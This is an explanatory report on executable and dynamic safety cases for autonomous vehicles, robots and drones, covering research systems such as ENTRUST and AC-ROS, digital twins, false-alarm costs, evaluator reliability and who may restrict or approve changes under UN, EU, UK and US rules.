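2. **Analyse.** The model checker PRISM calculates the expected measurements and energy use for each combination of sensors and speed. There are 7 combinations with at least one sensor on and 21 speeds, which makes 147 possible settings. The software discards those that violate R1 or R2 and picks the cheapest of the rest.
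3. **Plan.** It lists the actions needed: switch on sensor 1, switch off sensor 3 and increase the speed to 3.2 metres per second.
4. **Execute.** It carries out the plan. The vehicle now takes about 28 measurements per 10 metres and uses about 77 joules to take them.
5. **Complete the case.** It puts the new settings and PRISM's results into the placeholders and stores this version of the case.

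The case determines which requirements need evidence, but the controller chooses the settings using the comparison in step 2, before it completes the argument. The stored versions are still useful because an investigator can later see what evidence the controller had for each decision.

### The underwater trial

Calinescu and colleagues tested the controller in a simulator for 2,100 seconds of simulated time. They compared it with a vehicle that kept its initial settings throughout:

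| Slowed sensors | Accurate measurements per 10 m with fixed settings | Settings ENTRUST chose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s |
| 2 | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s |

Leaving all three sensors on would have produced enough measurements but exceeded the energy limit the whole time. In further tests with three to six sensors and random energy consumption, the controller always found suitable settings whenever they existed and otherwise set the speed to zero.

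However, a vehicle that never adapts is an easy baseline to beat. Engineers could have worked out the three responses in the table beforehand and stored them, much as they would for a ConSert. The trial shows that model checking can find good settings, but comparing it with stored responses would better test whether the vehicle needs it. Also, only R4 is a safety requirement. R1 to R3 concern the quality and efficiency of the survey, so taking seven measurements instead of 20 makes the survey poor but doesn't necessarily make the vehicle dangerous.

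PRISM checked all 147 settings in less than 1.5 seconds, which is within the 2-second limit. But the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Six sensors have 63 combinations, which makes 1,323 settings with the same 21 speeds. At the same rate of about 10 milliseconds per setting, the check would take about 13 seconds, and the real time would be longer because each model is also larger.

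Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of settings. They suggest saving recent results and checking likely future settings in advance, which in earlier work often cut the average time by more than a factor of ten. This would make ENTRUST more like a ConSert, since the vehicle would often use an answer computed before the change.

The evidence can be no more reliable than the model used to produce it. In this example, the controller starts a new analysis only when a sensor's measurement rate changes. If algae grew on a sensor and made its readings inaccurate without changing their rate, the controller would not start a new analysis. The safety case would still contain a correct calculation that the vehicle meets R1, even though most of the vehicle's measurements might be useless.

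### Using the argument to control a robot

*AC-ROS* (Cheng, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument a more direct role. The software reads a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation and uses it to set up the same cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution for a robot that runs on ROS. The evidence circles at the bottom of the diagram contain utility functions, formulas that the monitoring software uses to check conditions while the robot operates (*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, 2022).

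For the road-works car, one such function could compare the distance at which the car detected the last cones with the 40 metres it needs. A shorter distance would count against the claim about detection, and the software could look for a behaviour that restores support for the claim, such as driving more slowly. Changing the safety case would also change what the car monitors, so the two couldn't easily diverge. But a mistake in the diagram could then affect how the car drives.

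Cheng and colleagues implemented and tested the software on EvoRally, an autonomous vehicle built at one-fifth scale. The test goes further than the ENTRUST simulation because the safety case guided the software of an actual vehicle design. But a small research vehicle does little harm if it chooses badly, so the test can't show whether a full-size car could rely on the same approach.

### Cases that recombine

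Some systems change their structure as well as their settings. In a factory, one robot might use another robot's distance sensor when its own fails. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) propose dividing the safety case into modules that match the services in the system. When the robots combine their services in a new way, software combines the corresponding modules.

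Their example is a service that maps obstacles using a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. Each component has a module containing the argument for its failure rate, and the module for the whole service adds the three rates. With invented figures of 2, 5 and 1 failures per million hours, the total is 8, which is acceptable if the limit is 10. If the robot has to borrow a distance sensor with a rate of 6, the total becomes 12, and the software rejects that configuration.

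Mirzaei and colleagues count 20 possible configurations for two robots with three services each. This is the number of ways to choose any three of the six services, so it includes useless choices such as two distance sensors and no map generator. Only 8 (2 × 2 × 2) have one service of each type. Mirzaei and colleagues are still right that larger systems can have too many configurations to argue for individually. Twenty types of service with two options each would give more than a million.

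The method assumes that the argument for a basic service stays valid wherever the robots use it. That is doubtful for a borrowed sensor, because it observes the factory from a different position and its data arrive by radio, which can fail or cause delays. None of the three failure rates includes these effects. The developer would need to add another module for the connection and anticipate which other problems a new combination could create.

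Mirzaei and colleagues extended a design tool so that engineers can write the modules and link them to services. They leave to future work the formal conditions for each module and the automatic check that those conditions are compatible.

### Speed, surprises and trust

ENTRUST verifies every requirement again, which Mirzaei and colleagues argue takes too long for systems that need a new configuration approved quickly. The road-works car, for example, has to detect the cones from 40 metres away. At 50 km/h, it would travel about 21 metres, more than half that distance, during a 1.5-second check, so it would need to start slowing down before the check finished.

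A ConSert could respond almost as soon as its monitors report a change, because evaluating a few logic gates takes very little time. For example, it could allow a car to drive at 50 km/h when the monitors support detection from 40 metres. If they support detection from only 20 metres, it could allow 30 km/h, because the car needs about 16 metres to stop from that speed on a wet road. If neither condition held, the car would stop. The monitors might still be slow, as in SafeDrones, which reads the drone's battery level and processor temperature only once a second.

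ConSerts can only select from the behaviours that engineers have prepared, although a well-chosen default covers every combination of monitor results. ENTRUST can respond to a wider range of changes. Its engineers don't need to predict that sensor 3 will slow to exactly one measurement a second, because the model accepts any rate. Dynamic modular cases are meant to accept combinations of services that nobody has listed.

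None of these methods handles a kind of problem that its models and monitors don't cover. If a fishing net caught the underwater vehicle but the sensors kept operating at their usual rate, ENTRUST would not respond. If a road crew used a barrier that the car's monitors didn't recognise as unusual, the ConSert would continue to allow 50 km/h.

ENTRUST's flexibility requires more software to be trustworthy. With a ConSert, reviewers need evidence for the prepared arguments, the logic and the monitors. ENTRUST also relies on the mathematical model, PRISM and the program that runs the controller, all on board. Calinescu and colleagues support that program with a large set of tests, and PRISM with its long record of use and their own experience. They assume that the requirements are correct and that the vehicle carries out its commands properly, and leave both to a separate safety case.

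A developer could combine the two approaches by using model checking to search for acceptable behaviours while the car is parked. Engineers could review the results, and a ConSert could then choose among them on the road. The car would respond quickly, but it would still use the default in any situation outside the prepared set.

### The last resort

In the invented drone certificate, the emergency landing has no conditions because it is the fallback when all the other options fail. The safety argument for it must therefore hold even when the drone has no reliable position, its battery is failing and there may be people underneath. The landing in the spoofing trial was much easier because another drone guided it.

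ENTRUST's last resort for the underwater vehicle is to set its speed to zero. At its top speed of 5 metres per second, the vehicle can travel 10 metres before the 2-second limit expires. Calinescu and colleagues proved that the controller will then eventually plan a speed of zero, but the formula they proved sets no deadline for carrying out the plan. The proof also doesn't show that a stationary vehicle is safe, which depends on currents and nearby vessels. In their second example, a currency-trading system, the last resort is to skip a trade. Skipping a trade avoids acting on outdated prices, but it could leave a customer unable to sell a falling currency.

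Abeywickrama and colleagues' inspection robot has a similar problem. After it stops at the critical radiation level, it has to wait for somebody to recover it. Stopping prevents the robot from driving into something but leaves it in one of the most dangerous places on its route, where a person might have to go to fetch it.

Getting to the safe state can also be dangerous. If the two trucks lose their radio link, the follower has to drop back. Travelling 2 metres per second slower than the leader, it would take 15 seconds to add 30 metres to the gap, and until then it would be closer than its remaining guarantees allow. Reich and colleagues' certificates specify which gap is safe under each set of conditions, so the developer would need a separate argument that moving from one gap to another is safe.

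At the road works, the car's last resort would be a minimal risk condition, such as stopping in its lane. The developer would have to show that the car can stop safely without the cone detector, because the car is most likely to need this last resort when the detector has failed.

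## Who decides what happens when the case no longer holds?

Once the road-works car has stopped in its lane, somebody has to decide whether it may drive on, whether other cars may use the street, and whether the company may keep operating. The car has seconds to act and little more than its own sensor data. A safety engineer has hours or days and can look at data from the whole fleet. A regulator usually needs weeks or longer but has the legal power to stop the company from operating.

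Waiting for the slowest decision can be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass two road closures a day, and a new barrier has raised the detector's miss rate from one closure in 1,000 to one in 100. The fleet now misses 20 closures a day. If nobody restricts the cars in the meantime, they miss 40 closures while an engineer takes two days to decide, or 840 while a regulator takes six weeks. Whoever can act first should therefore restrict the cars, and others can decide later whether the restriction was right.

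Loosening a limit should require more authority than tightening one. A car may slow down without approval, but it shouldn't decide that detecting cones from 25 metres is good enough. An engineer may keep the fleet off certain streets but shouldn't decide that a higher death rate is acceptable. A public authority should make that decision, because the road workers who bear the risk have no say in how the company runs its cars.

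### Seconds: the car

The car should choose only among behaviours that people have already approved, as it would with a conditional safety certificate. It can slow down, stop or ask for help, but it should not change the safety argument. Even a restriction on the car's behaviour needs approval in advance, since a sudden stop can cause a crash or block an ambulance.

It is less clear when a stopped car may start again. A car that stopped for snow could reasonably continue when the snow clears, but somebody should first inspect one that stopped because two brake sensors gave conflicting readings. In September 2026, Britain asked a UN working group whether a driving feature should stay switched off after such a stop, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

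In another paper for the same group, Britain listed two kinds of remote support besides remote assistance and remote driving. Remote termination disables the driving features until somebody lifts the order, and remote fleet management means observing the cars without driving them. Termination is the quickest way for an engineer to restrict a whole fleet, but it must let moving cars reach a safe place first. Britain also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

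### Hours or days: the safety engineer

An engineer can investigate things the software can't check, such as whether road crews have changed their habits. The engineer can also recognise that an indicator is faulty, or that a restriction would send the cars onto a more dangerous road.

A doctoral project at KU Leuven in Belgium, *Assuring the safety of autonomous systems through human-centered executable assurance cases*, aims to give engineers better tools for deciding what to do when a safety case no longer holds. The project treats the move from a static case to a system that guarantees its own safety as too big to make at once, so it proposes an intermediate step that combines an executable case with a digital twin, a continuously updated model of the system. The case would show the engineer which claims had lost their support. The engineer would use the twin to re-examine those claims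 and their assumptions, then choose a response.

Laure Buysse, a researcher on the project, has published some of the groundwork. Researchportal.be lists a 2022 paper on converting safety cases from GSN diagrams to the machine-readable SACM format, and a 2023 hazard analysis of a collaborative robot and a mobile robot. To find out whether these tools help engineers make better decisions, researchers would have to compare how engineers handle the same problems with and without them.

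The Academic Positions advertisement for COSAIN, a newer KU Leuven project, describes executable safety cases that evolve during operation and interact with the system's perception and control. Such a system could make some of the choices that the earlier project leaves to an engineer.

### Testing an assumption on a digital twin

At the road works, the software withdrew its support for A1, the assumption that the test images represent real sites, because only 170 of the last 200 closures resembled them. The engineer now has to find out whether the other 30 matter. With a digital twin, the work could go like this:

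1. **Match the twin to the cars.** The engineer loads the current software version and the latest measurements of reaction time, brake wear and camera condition.
2. **Replay known events.** The twin drives through recorded closures that used the new barrier. It should detect the barrier from about the same distances as the real cars did. If it doesn't, the engineer has to correct the twin before going further.
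3. **Change the conditions.** The engineer adds rain, dusk, low sun, or a worker standing just behind the first barrier.
4. **Try the possible responses.** The twin repeats the difficult runs at lower speeds or on other routes.
5. **Choose and record.** The engineer selects a response, writes down the reason and sets a date to review it.

Suppose the twin detects the barrier from 45 metres on a dry day but from only 25 metres in rain at dusk. A car at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop on a wet road, so it would drive into the closure. At 30 km/h it needs about 16 metres. The engineer could limit the cars to 30 km/h in the rain on every street where the city has given this contractor a permit. The limit shouldn't depend on the car recognising the barrier, because that ability is in doubt.

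The second step works only if the cars recorded the right things. *VERSACE*, the Swedish university KTH's description of a research project on automated driving, explains that engineers can use field data to confirm or refute an assumption only if they can connect the data to the concepts used in the design. If the safety case refers to "closures marked in the usual way" but the car logs only "object, 70% confidence", engineers can't find the relevant recordings.

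A twin can also represent several machines at once, which could help with combinations of machines that nobody has assessed. *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* describes a project that demonstrated a safety framework on quarry operations with autonomous haulers, wheel loaders, excavators and crushers. The framework included safety analysis with a digital twin and updates to the safety arguments.

### When the twin repeats the mistake

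A twin is much less useful if its builders reuse the models behind the original safety case. Suppose the twin and the safety case both assume that the car can brake at 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, but wet leaves reduce this to 2. The real stopping distance from 50 km/h is then about 55 metres, while the twin calculates 39. Replaying recorded closures wouldn't reveal the error unless one of the cars in them had braked hard on wet leaves.

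The engineer would also place too much trust in a successful test, because it looks the same whether or not the twin shares the errors behind a false assumption. Suppose they think an assumption has a 50% chance of being false, and the twin exposes 90% of false assumptions without ever rejecting a true one. If the assumption passes, the chance that it is false falls to about 9%. But if the twin shares the errors behind half of the false assumptions, it exposes only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 35%. If it shares all the errors, the chance stays at 50%.

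One safeguard is to have the twin predict events before engineers see the measurements, especially events unlike those used to build it. Another is to have a separate team build parts of the twin from different data. The twin can also have its own assurance case. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) develops one for a model of UK airspace. Such a case makes the twin's assumptions visible, but gives the engineer a second case to keep up to date.

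Digital twins can carry out some checks without an engineer. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) proposes that a drone give its partner a twin containing its intended behaviour and safety rules, and presents a proof of concept with two drones. The partner compares the drone's behaviour with the twin's predictions and also considers the drone's reputation with others. This check could expose a faulty or hijacked drone that departs from its declared behaviour, but a drone that faithfully followed an unsafe plan would pass.

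### NASA's rover on a table

NASA has built part of the link between a safety case and the people who supervise a system. Sljivo and colleagues worked on Troupe, a project to develop a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together. Operators monitor the rovers through ground control software that displays their data on screens.

The demonstration concerned the hazard that a rover is wrong about its own position and might hit an obstacle or stay stuck while waiting for a reliable position. Because the position sensor is noisy, the rover uses a Kalman filter, which combines successive readings into a steadier estimate. Very large errors can distort that estimate, so two further controls are meant to remove them first. One rejects values outside a fixed range, and the other looks for changes in position that are impossible given how the rover moves. The team initially estimated that each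 control would catch 99% of the large errors it was meant to stop.

Engineers used these controls in the safety case to choose what to measure, such as the number of position errors detected. They wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English, which a program called FRET turned into logical formulas. Other tools generated monitors from the formulas. The monitors ran on the rover and sent results to the operators' screens.

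In the test, one rover stood still on a table for 60 seconds. It was then moved around on the table for 30 seconds, taken off and put back, and later moved away quickly and returned. The monitor reported violations when the estimated position and speed were unreasonable, as intended. The quality of the position signal sometimes fell below its best range but became critical only during start-up.

The test shows that engineers can build a working display from a safety case. It doesn't show whether the controls catch 99% of large errors, because the monitor counts only the errors it detects. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the team would need about 299 large errors identified without the monitor, and the controls would have to catch them all. One of the two monitoring tools ran only once a second, so it could miss problems lasting less than a second.

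The measurements are also only displayed on a screen. Sljivo and colleagues leave feeding them back into the safety case to future work, so an operator who sees a violation still has to work out which claims it affects. KU Leuven's proposal needs that feedback, because the engineer would start from the claim that had lost its support.

### Why the engineer isn't a human fallback

A human fallback has to take control in time to prevent harm, and an engineer who revises the safety case can't act that quickly. By the time they have read the first alert, the car at the road works has either stopped or entered the closed lane, so their decision protects the workers at the next closure instead.

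The developer can check that the safety case accounts for this difference by assuming that no engineer will respond. Each car must still be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. If it can't, the company is relying on a human fallback that doesn't exist, and it can't use the engineer to justify a lower controllability rating.

The engineer does affect how long the fleet relies on a false assumption. In the earlier example, with 20 missed closures a day, responding in one day instead of three prevents 40 misses. The safety case might therefore claim that engineers restrict the fleet within 24 hours of an indicator being violated. Because this claim is about people, it needs evidence such as drills and records of past response times, including at weekends.

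A company could also accidentally make the engineer a fallback. If its cars continue past a possible road closure unless an engineer objects within ten seconds, the engineer has to watch constantly for a rare event and react at once, which people do badly. If the cars instead wait until someone approves the route, a slow answer causes a delay rather than a collision, though the stopped cars may still be in the way.

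### Weeks or longer: the regulator

The regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, whether to accept the original case, and whether the cars may operate in new conditions. It doesn't depend on the company's profits, and it can compare several companies, including how their cars behave around each other. It also has to decide whether to keep trusting a company to manage its own restrictions when that company's fixes keep failing. Regulators can act faster when the danger is immediate, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days after three cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

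Under UN Regulation No. 185, the new UN rules for driverless systems, authorities judge a safety case. More than half of the 62 parties to the underlying agreement voted on the rules in June 2026, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. An official at the UN body expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, which fits the six-month objection period that began on 30 July. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system (UN News, 2026).

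Under this agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Authorities in those countries therefore depend on the approving authority's judgement of the safety case, and need to hear quickly if that judgement no longer holds.

The United States supported a parallel set of rules that doesn't include mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start writing the rules into its own law, and must give the UN forum its reasons if it decides it can't. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and road works, but it is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

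These are the main requirements in late 2026:

| Rules | Safety case | Monitoring and reporting | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Required, and an authority reviews it | Required | The authority decides whether a change to the approved vehicle type needs further approval; limits for software updates are still under discussion |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The authority assesses a "safety concept" and test results | Required | The authority decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one |
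| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to secondary rules | The government must monitor performance; secondary rules set companies' duties | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Part of a revision that began in 2025 | Required | The state must approve wider operating conditions |
| UL 4600, a voluntary standard | Required | Required, using safety performance indicators | The developer reassesses the case; the standard creates no public authority |

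The EU's safety concept serves much the same purpose as a safety case. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities assess whether it deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use. A separate law, Regulation 2018/858, requires them to tell the authority about changes to the details it approved.

Britain's Act requires an authorisation to specify where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself. The government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, written for the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help prepare for deployment in the UK.

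### What the regulator gets to hear

A regulator can respond only to problems it knows about. The draft UN rules required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These include failing to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, when the car needs to.

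However, SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out that the text doesn't require a report under this heading when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place. If the road-works car stopped just past a blind bend and nobody hit it, the manufacturer wouldn't have to tell the regulator under this requirement. An engineer would still want to know, because the event would cast doubt on the claim that the car stops safely.

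Practical drift might also go unreported. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would delete references to identified reductions in safety margins from the explanation of which performance problems count as an unreasonable risk. This may be reasonable, since reporting every small reduction could overwhelm an authority, but a shrinking margin is often the only sign of drift before an accident.

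Leading indicators could help regulators decide which reductions matter. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first measured the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the second measured the time until a collision if nothing changed. The first scored 0.883 and the second 0.832 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

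These scores are promising, but the data came from SHRP2, a study of ordinary drivers in the United States. Driverless cars may crash in different ways, and neither indicator would reveal a car that drives smoothly into an empty closed lane. Crashes are also so rare that a threshold with few false alarms per mile could still produce far more false alarms than real warnings.

### Can a safety case change without fresh approval?

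Who decides depends on what changes. Software should be able to record without approval that 170 of the last 200 closures resembled the test images, because this adds evidence without altering the argument. If the authority had to approve every such entry, the case would be out of date before the approval arrived. Keeping the cars off a street should not need approval either. But retraining the detector changes the car, and accepting more missed closures changes the level of safety the authority approved, so both should need its approval.

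Software updates are the hardest to classify. An early plan for further work on the UN rules, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects still to settle. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating how companies manage their AI, including data, testing, changes and monitoring. One aim was to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update.

This would let a company correct a dangerous fault quickly, but the authority would have to trust the company to recognise when an update had introduced a new one. Waymo's August 2025 release, which apparently caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, shows how difficult that can be. Japan raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. These systems are hard to inspect, so engineers may struggle to explain the cause of an accident or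 say which claims an update affects.

Responsibility could also be divided between companies. Britain has considered letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for each model of car, but the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If the supplier held the detection data and the carmaker held the vehicle's approval, they would need to agree beforehand which of them could restrict the fleet.

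One solution is for the authority to approve certain changes in advance. US law already allows this for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them, and changes within the approved plan need no new application. For the road-works car, an authority could let engineers lower speeds or close streets to the fleet immediately. They could return to the original limits after the indicators had recovered and an independent reviewer had agreed. Any change to the required detection rate of 999 in 1,000 would still need the authority's approval.

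### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to use safety cases. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes maintaining these cases with methods from driverless cars, including machine-checkable arguments and safety performance indicators. Software would help people revise a case as evidence arrived. The paper's example concerns a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. But a general-purpose model has no operational design domain comparable to a car's, and no obvious equivalent of pulling over. Users can give it new tools or discover new ways to use it, so the risk may rise even if the developer changes nothing. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,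 2026) argues more broadly that existing work on these cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a model and relies too heavily on tests finding no dangerous behaviour, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Updating a case after release would address only part of this criticism, since the developer would also need evidence about choices made before and during training.

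## What can an executable case still get wrong?

An executable safety case can mislead the engineers and regulators who rely on it. The software may show a claim as supported when the car is dangerous, or report a violation when nothing is wrong.

### Hazards that nobody listed

An executable case re-evaluates only the claims it contains. Suppose a road crew stretches a cable across the street at windscreen height while lifting a sign into place. If the hazard analysis never considered such cables, the road-works case has no claim about them and no indicator they could violate. The car could drive into the cable while the software showed every claim as supported. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that continuous assurance methods need triggers specified in advance.

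More driving helps much only if there are few enough kinds of surprise to find most of them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares the problem to studying a lottery from a sample of a million tickets, which probably won't include a top prize. Suppose the car mishandles 10,000 kinds of unusual closure, and each kind makes up one in 10 million closures, so that together they account for one in 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each passing two closures a day, would meet about 730 of them in a year, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers fixed every kind the fleet met, the failure rate would fall by only about 7%.

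If the same risk came from just 100 kinds of closure, the fleet would meet almost all of them within the year. Engineers can tell the two situations apart by counting repeats. With 100 kinds, about 630 of the 730 surprises would repeat an earlier one, compared with about 26 in the first situation. Counting repeats works only for surprises that somebody notices. Koopman also warns that retraining on a known problem doesn't always fix it.

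Monitoring for unfamiliar images can help catch more surprises, but a dangerous scene can consist entirely of familiar things. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and elsewhere a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but at the worker's sign it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes a surprise that is harder to detect, in which the system's underlying dynamics change while its data still look normal. Detectors of unusual data are poorly suited to finding such changes.

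*DRSPI* (2022) argues that indicators on more detailed claims, placed deep enough in the argument, can reveal an unforeseen problem before it causes harm. For example, the road-works car could predict where each object will be in one second and then check the prediction. A worker walking backwards or a trailer rolling downhill might violate this indicator even if no engineer had thought of either, but the cable wouldn't if no sensor detected it.

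Near misses are useful because engineers can count them without knowing their causes beforehand. But if a worker jumps clear of a car that never detected them, the car records an uneventful trip. The developer would learn of the near miss only if the worker had an easy way to report it.

Some hazards involve no faulty part. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a search for ways that a US missile defence system could launch by accident. She reports that the search found so many that it delayed testing and deployment by six months, and that in many of them every component was operating as intended. In those cases, indicators on the individual components would all have been satisfied. Her method, STPA, starts from the commands that parts of a system give each other and looks for ways these could become unsafe.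 A developer can use a method like this to identify more hazards before writing any indicators.

Koopman expects that robotaxis will depend on remote assistants in rare situations for a long time. But a car won't call for help if its software overestimates how well it can handle the situation, and many cars may call at once, for example during a power cut. If 1,000 cars called 20 assistants who needed one minute per car, helping them all would take 50 minutes.

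### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks for violations every 10 seconds and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of its checks. It makes 360 checks an hour, so each car has an average of 0.36 false alarms an hour (360 × 0.001). If 1,000 cars each drive for 10 hours a day and stop at every alarm, the fleet makes 3,600 needless stops a day. Reducing that to one needless stop per car every 30 days would require a false alarm rate of one in 108,000 checks.

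Adding indicators makes false alarms more frequent, because under the strict combining rule a single violated indicator leaves the top claim unsupported. With 50 independent indicators, each wrong 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a window is 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), which works out to about 18 false alarms an hour for each car.

A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, leave the car on a railway crossing or block an ambulance. As Koopman and Widen (2024) point out, a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash may increase the risk to everyone else.

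Suppose one needless stop in 10,000 injures somebody. The fleet has 10 real violations a day, and one in 100 of them would injure somebody if the car didn't stop. The monitor's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in normal driving and 4 during a real violation.

| The car stops when the score is | Needless stops a day | Real violations caught, out of 10 | Injuries caused in 100 days | Injuries prevented in 100 days |
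|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.09 | 3,600 | 8.2 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Above 4.26 | 36 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Above 3.09 in two windows running | 3.6 | 6.7 | 0.04 | Up to 6.7 |

The first rule causes over four times as many injuries as it prevents. Raising the threshold solves this but lets six of the ten real violations through.

Requiring two windows in a row looks best, but the car then has to wait another 10 seconds, and at 50 km/h it travels 139 metres in that time. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive windows are independent, but low sun can last longer than 10 seconds and affect both. If half of the 3,600 false alarms continue into a second window, the fleet still makes 1,800 needless stops.

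It would help if the car slowed to 30 km/h at the first alarm and stopped only at the second. It would cover about 83 metres while waiting for the second alarm, and could stop within about 16 metres on a wet road if something appeared ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures both a monitor's safety gain and its availability cost, meaning how much it reduces the system's performance. Developers need both figures, because a monitor that kept the car parked would never miss a violation but would make the car useless.

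False alarms also affect the people who review them. Under the first rule, only about one alarm in 440 is real. A remote assistant who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too, like the train driver who learned to cancel the buzzer.

### Can the evaluator be trusted?

The evaluator is the software that re-evaluates the claims, together with the sensors and data links that supply it. Ratiu and colleagues looked for ways to challenge the use of safety performance indicators, but they did not challenge the claim that the system collects violations dependably, which they considered less uncertain than the others. That is reasonable, since engineers know how to build reliable data links, but a developer still has to support the claim because every automatic result relies on it.

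The evaluator can fail together with the car. If it runs on the same computer as the driving software, a power fault may disable both. If it checks the camera using the camera's own confidence score, it will share the camera's mistakes. A separate computer and a different type of sensor would help, but the evaluator can't be fully independent because it needs data from the car. The evaluator's safety case should list everything it shares with the car and explain what happens when each shared part fails.

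Silent failures are particularly dangerous, because a display that has stopped updating may look the same as one with nothing to report. Engineers can test for this by inserting a false record, such as a series of late cone detections, and checking that G2 becomes unsupported. Suppose the evaluator fails silently once in 10,000 operating hours on average. If engineers test it every 70 hours, or about once a week, it would be failing unnoticed about 0.35% of the time. With one test a year, that would rise to about 16%. The test covers only the path from the inserted record onwards, so it wouldn't reveal a faulty camera.

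An executable case also gives attackers a new target. Somebody who changed the permitted number of late detections from 10 to 1,000 could hide a dangerous fault without touching the car. A forged message that A1 had failed might stop the whole fleet at once and block the city's streets. The developer can have the cars reject any case without a valid digital signature, require two people to approve a new threshold, and limit what a remote message can make a moving car do. But a signature shows only where data came from, so if someone paints a barrier to confuse the camera, the car will still sign and send the false reading.

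Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, suits the evaluator well because the evaluator's rules are simple. One useful property to prove is that if an item of evidence is unsupported, every claim that depends on it is unsupported too. GSN forbids loops, so the software can evaluate each claim after everything below it. Under the combining rule, the claims directly above the unsupported evidence are then unsupported, as are the claims above those, and so on up to G1. Engineers would still have to prove that the program follows the rule. The proof also can't show that the diagram contains the right connections or that 40 metres is the right distance.

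The evaluator needs a safety case of its own. If that case were executable too, it would need a second evaluator, which would need its own safety case, and so on. The developer can avoid this by keeping the evaluator small and changing it rarely, so that people can review a static case for it. The monitors that handle immediate danger should also keep working when the evaluator is switched off.

### What the rules leave out

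The rule for A1 requires 190 of the last 200 closures to resemble the test images. The engineer who chose 190 may have had good reasons, such as knowing which differences the detector could tolerate, but the software stores only the number. Two years later, a colleague who is tired of false alarms might lower it to 180 without knowing why 190 was chosen.

Gohar and colleagues warn that staff turnover makes it hard to revisit earlier reasoning. They propose a standard card for each defeater (a specific reason to doubt the case). The card records who raised the doubt and when, where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. They based the card on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and tried it in two case studies, but have not yet tested whether it helps other engineers.

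Rules also tend to set sharp boundaries where an engineer would see a gradual change. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that software may be uncertain whether a condition such as rain or night applies. The road-works case excludes snow, so a yes-or-no rule has to decide whether sleet counts as snow. An engineer might call the conditions marginal and ask for a lower speed. Software can calculate with such uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the numbers, which raises the difficulties already described.

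Writing the whole argument formally isn't a practical solution. Sivakumar and colleagues report that fully formal notations are unmanageable in industry, where engineers typically write safety cases as free text. Text is flexible, but software can't easily check it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a plain-language explanation of why the system is safe, backed by formal logic. An executable case could show the explanation beside each rule and require an engineer to reread it before changing the rule. Reviewers would also have to check that the rule and its explanation agree, since a rule can require less than its explanation says, as happened with the inspection robot's caution mode.

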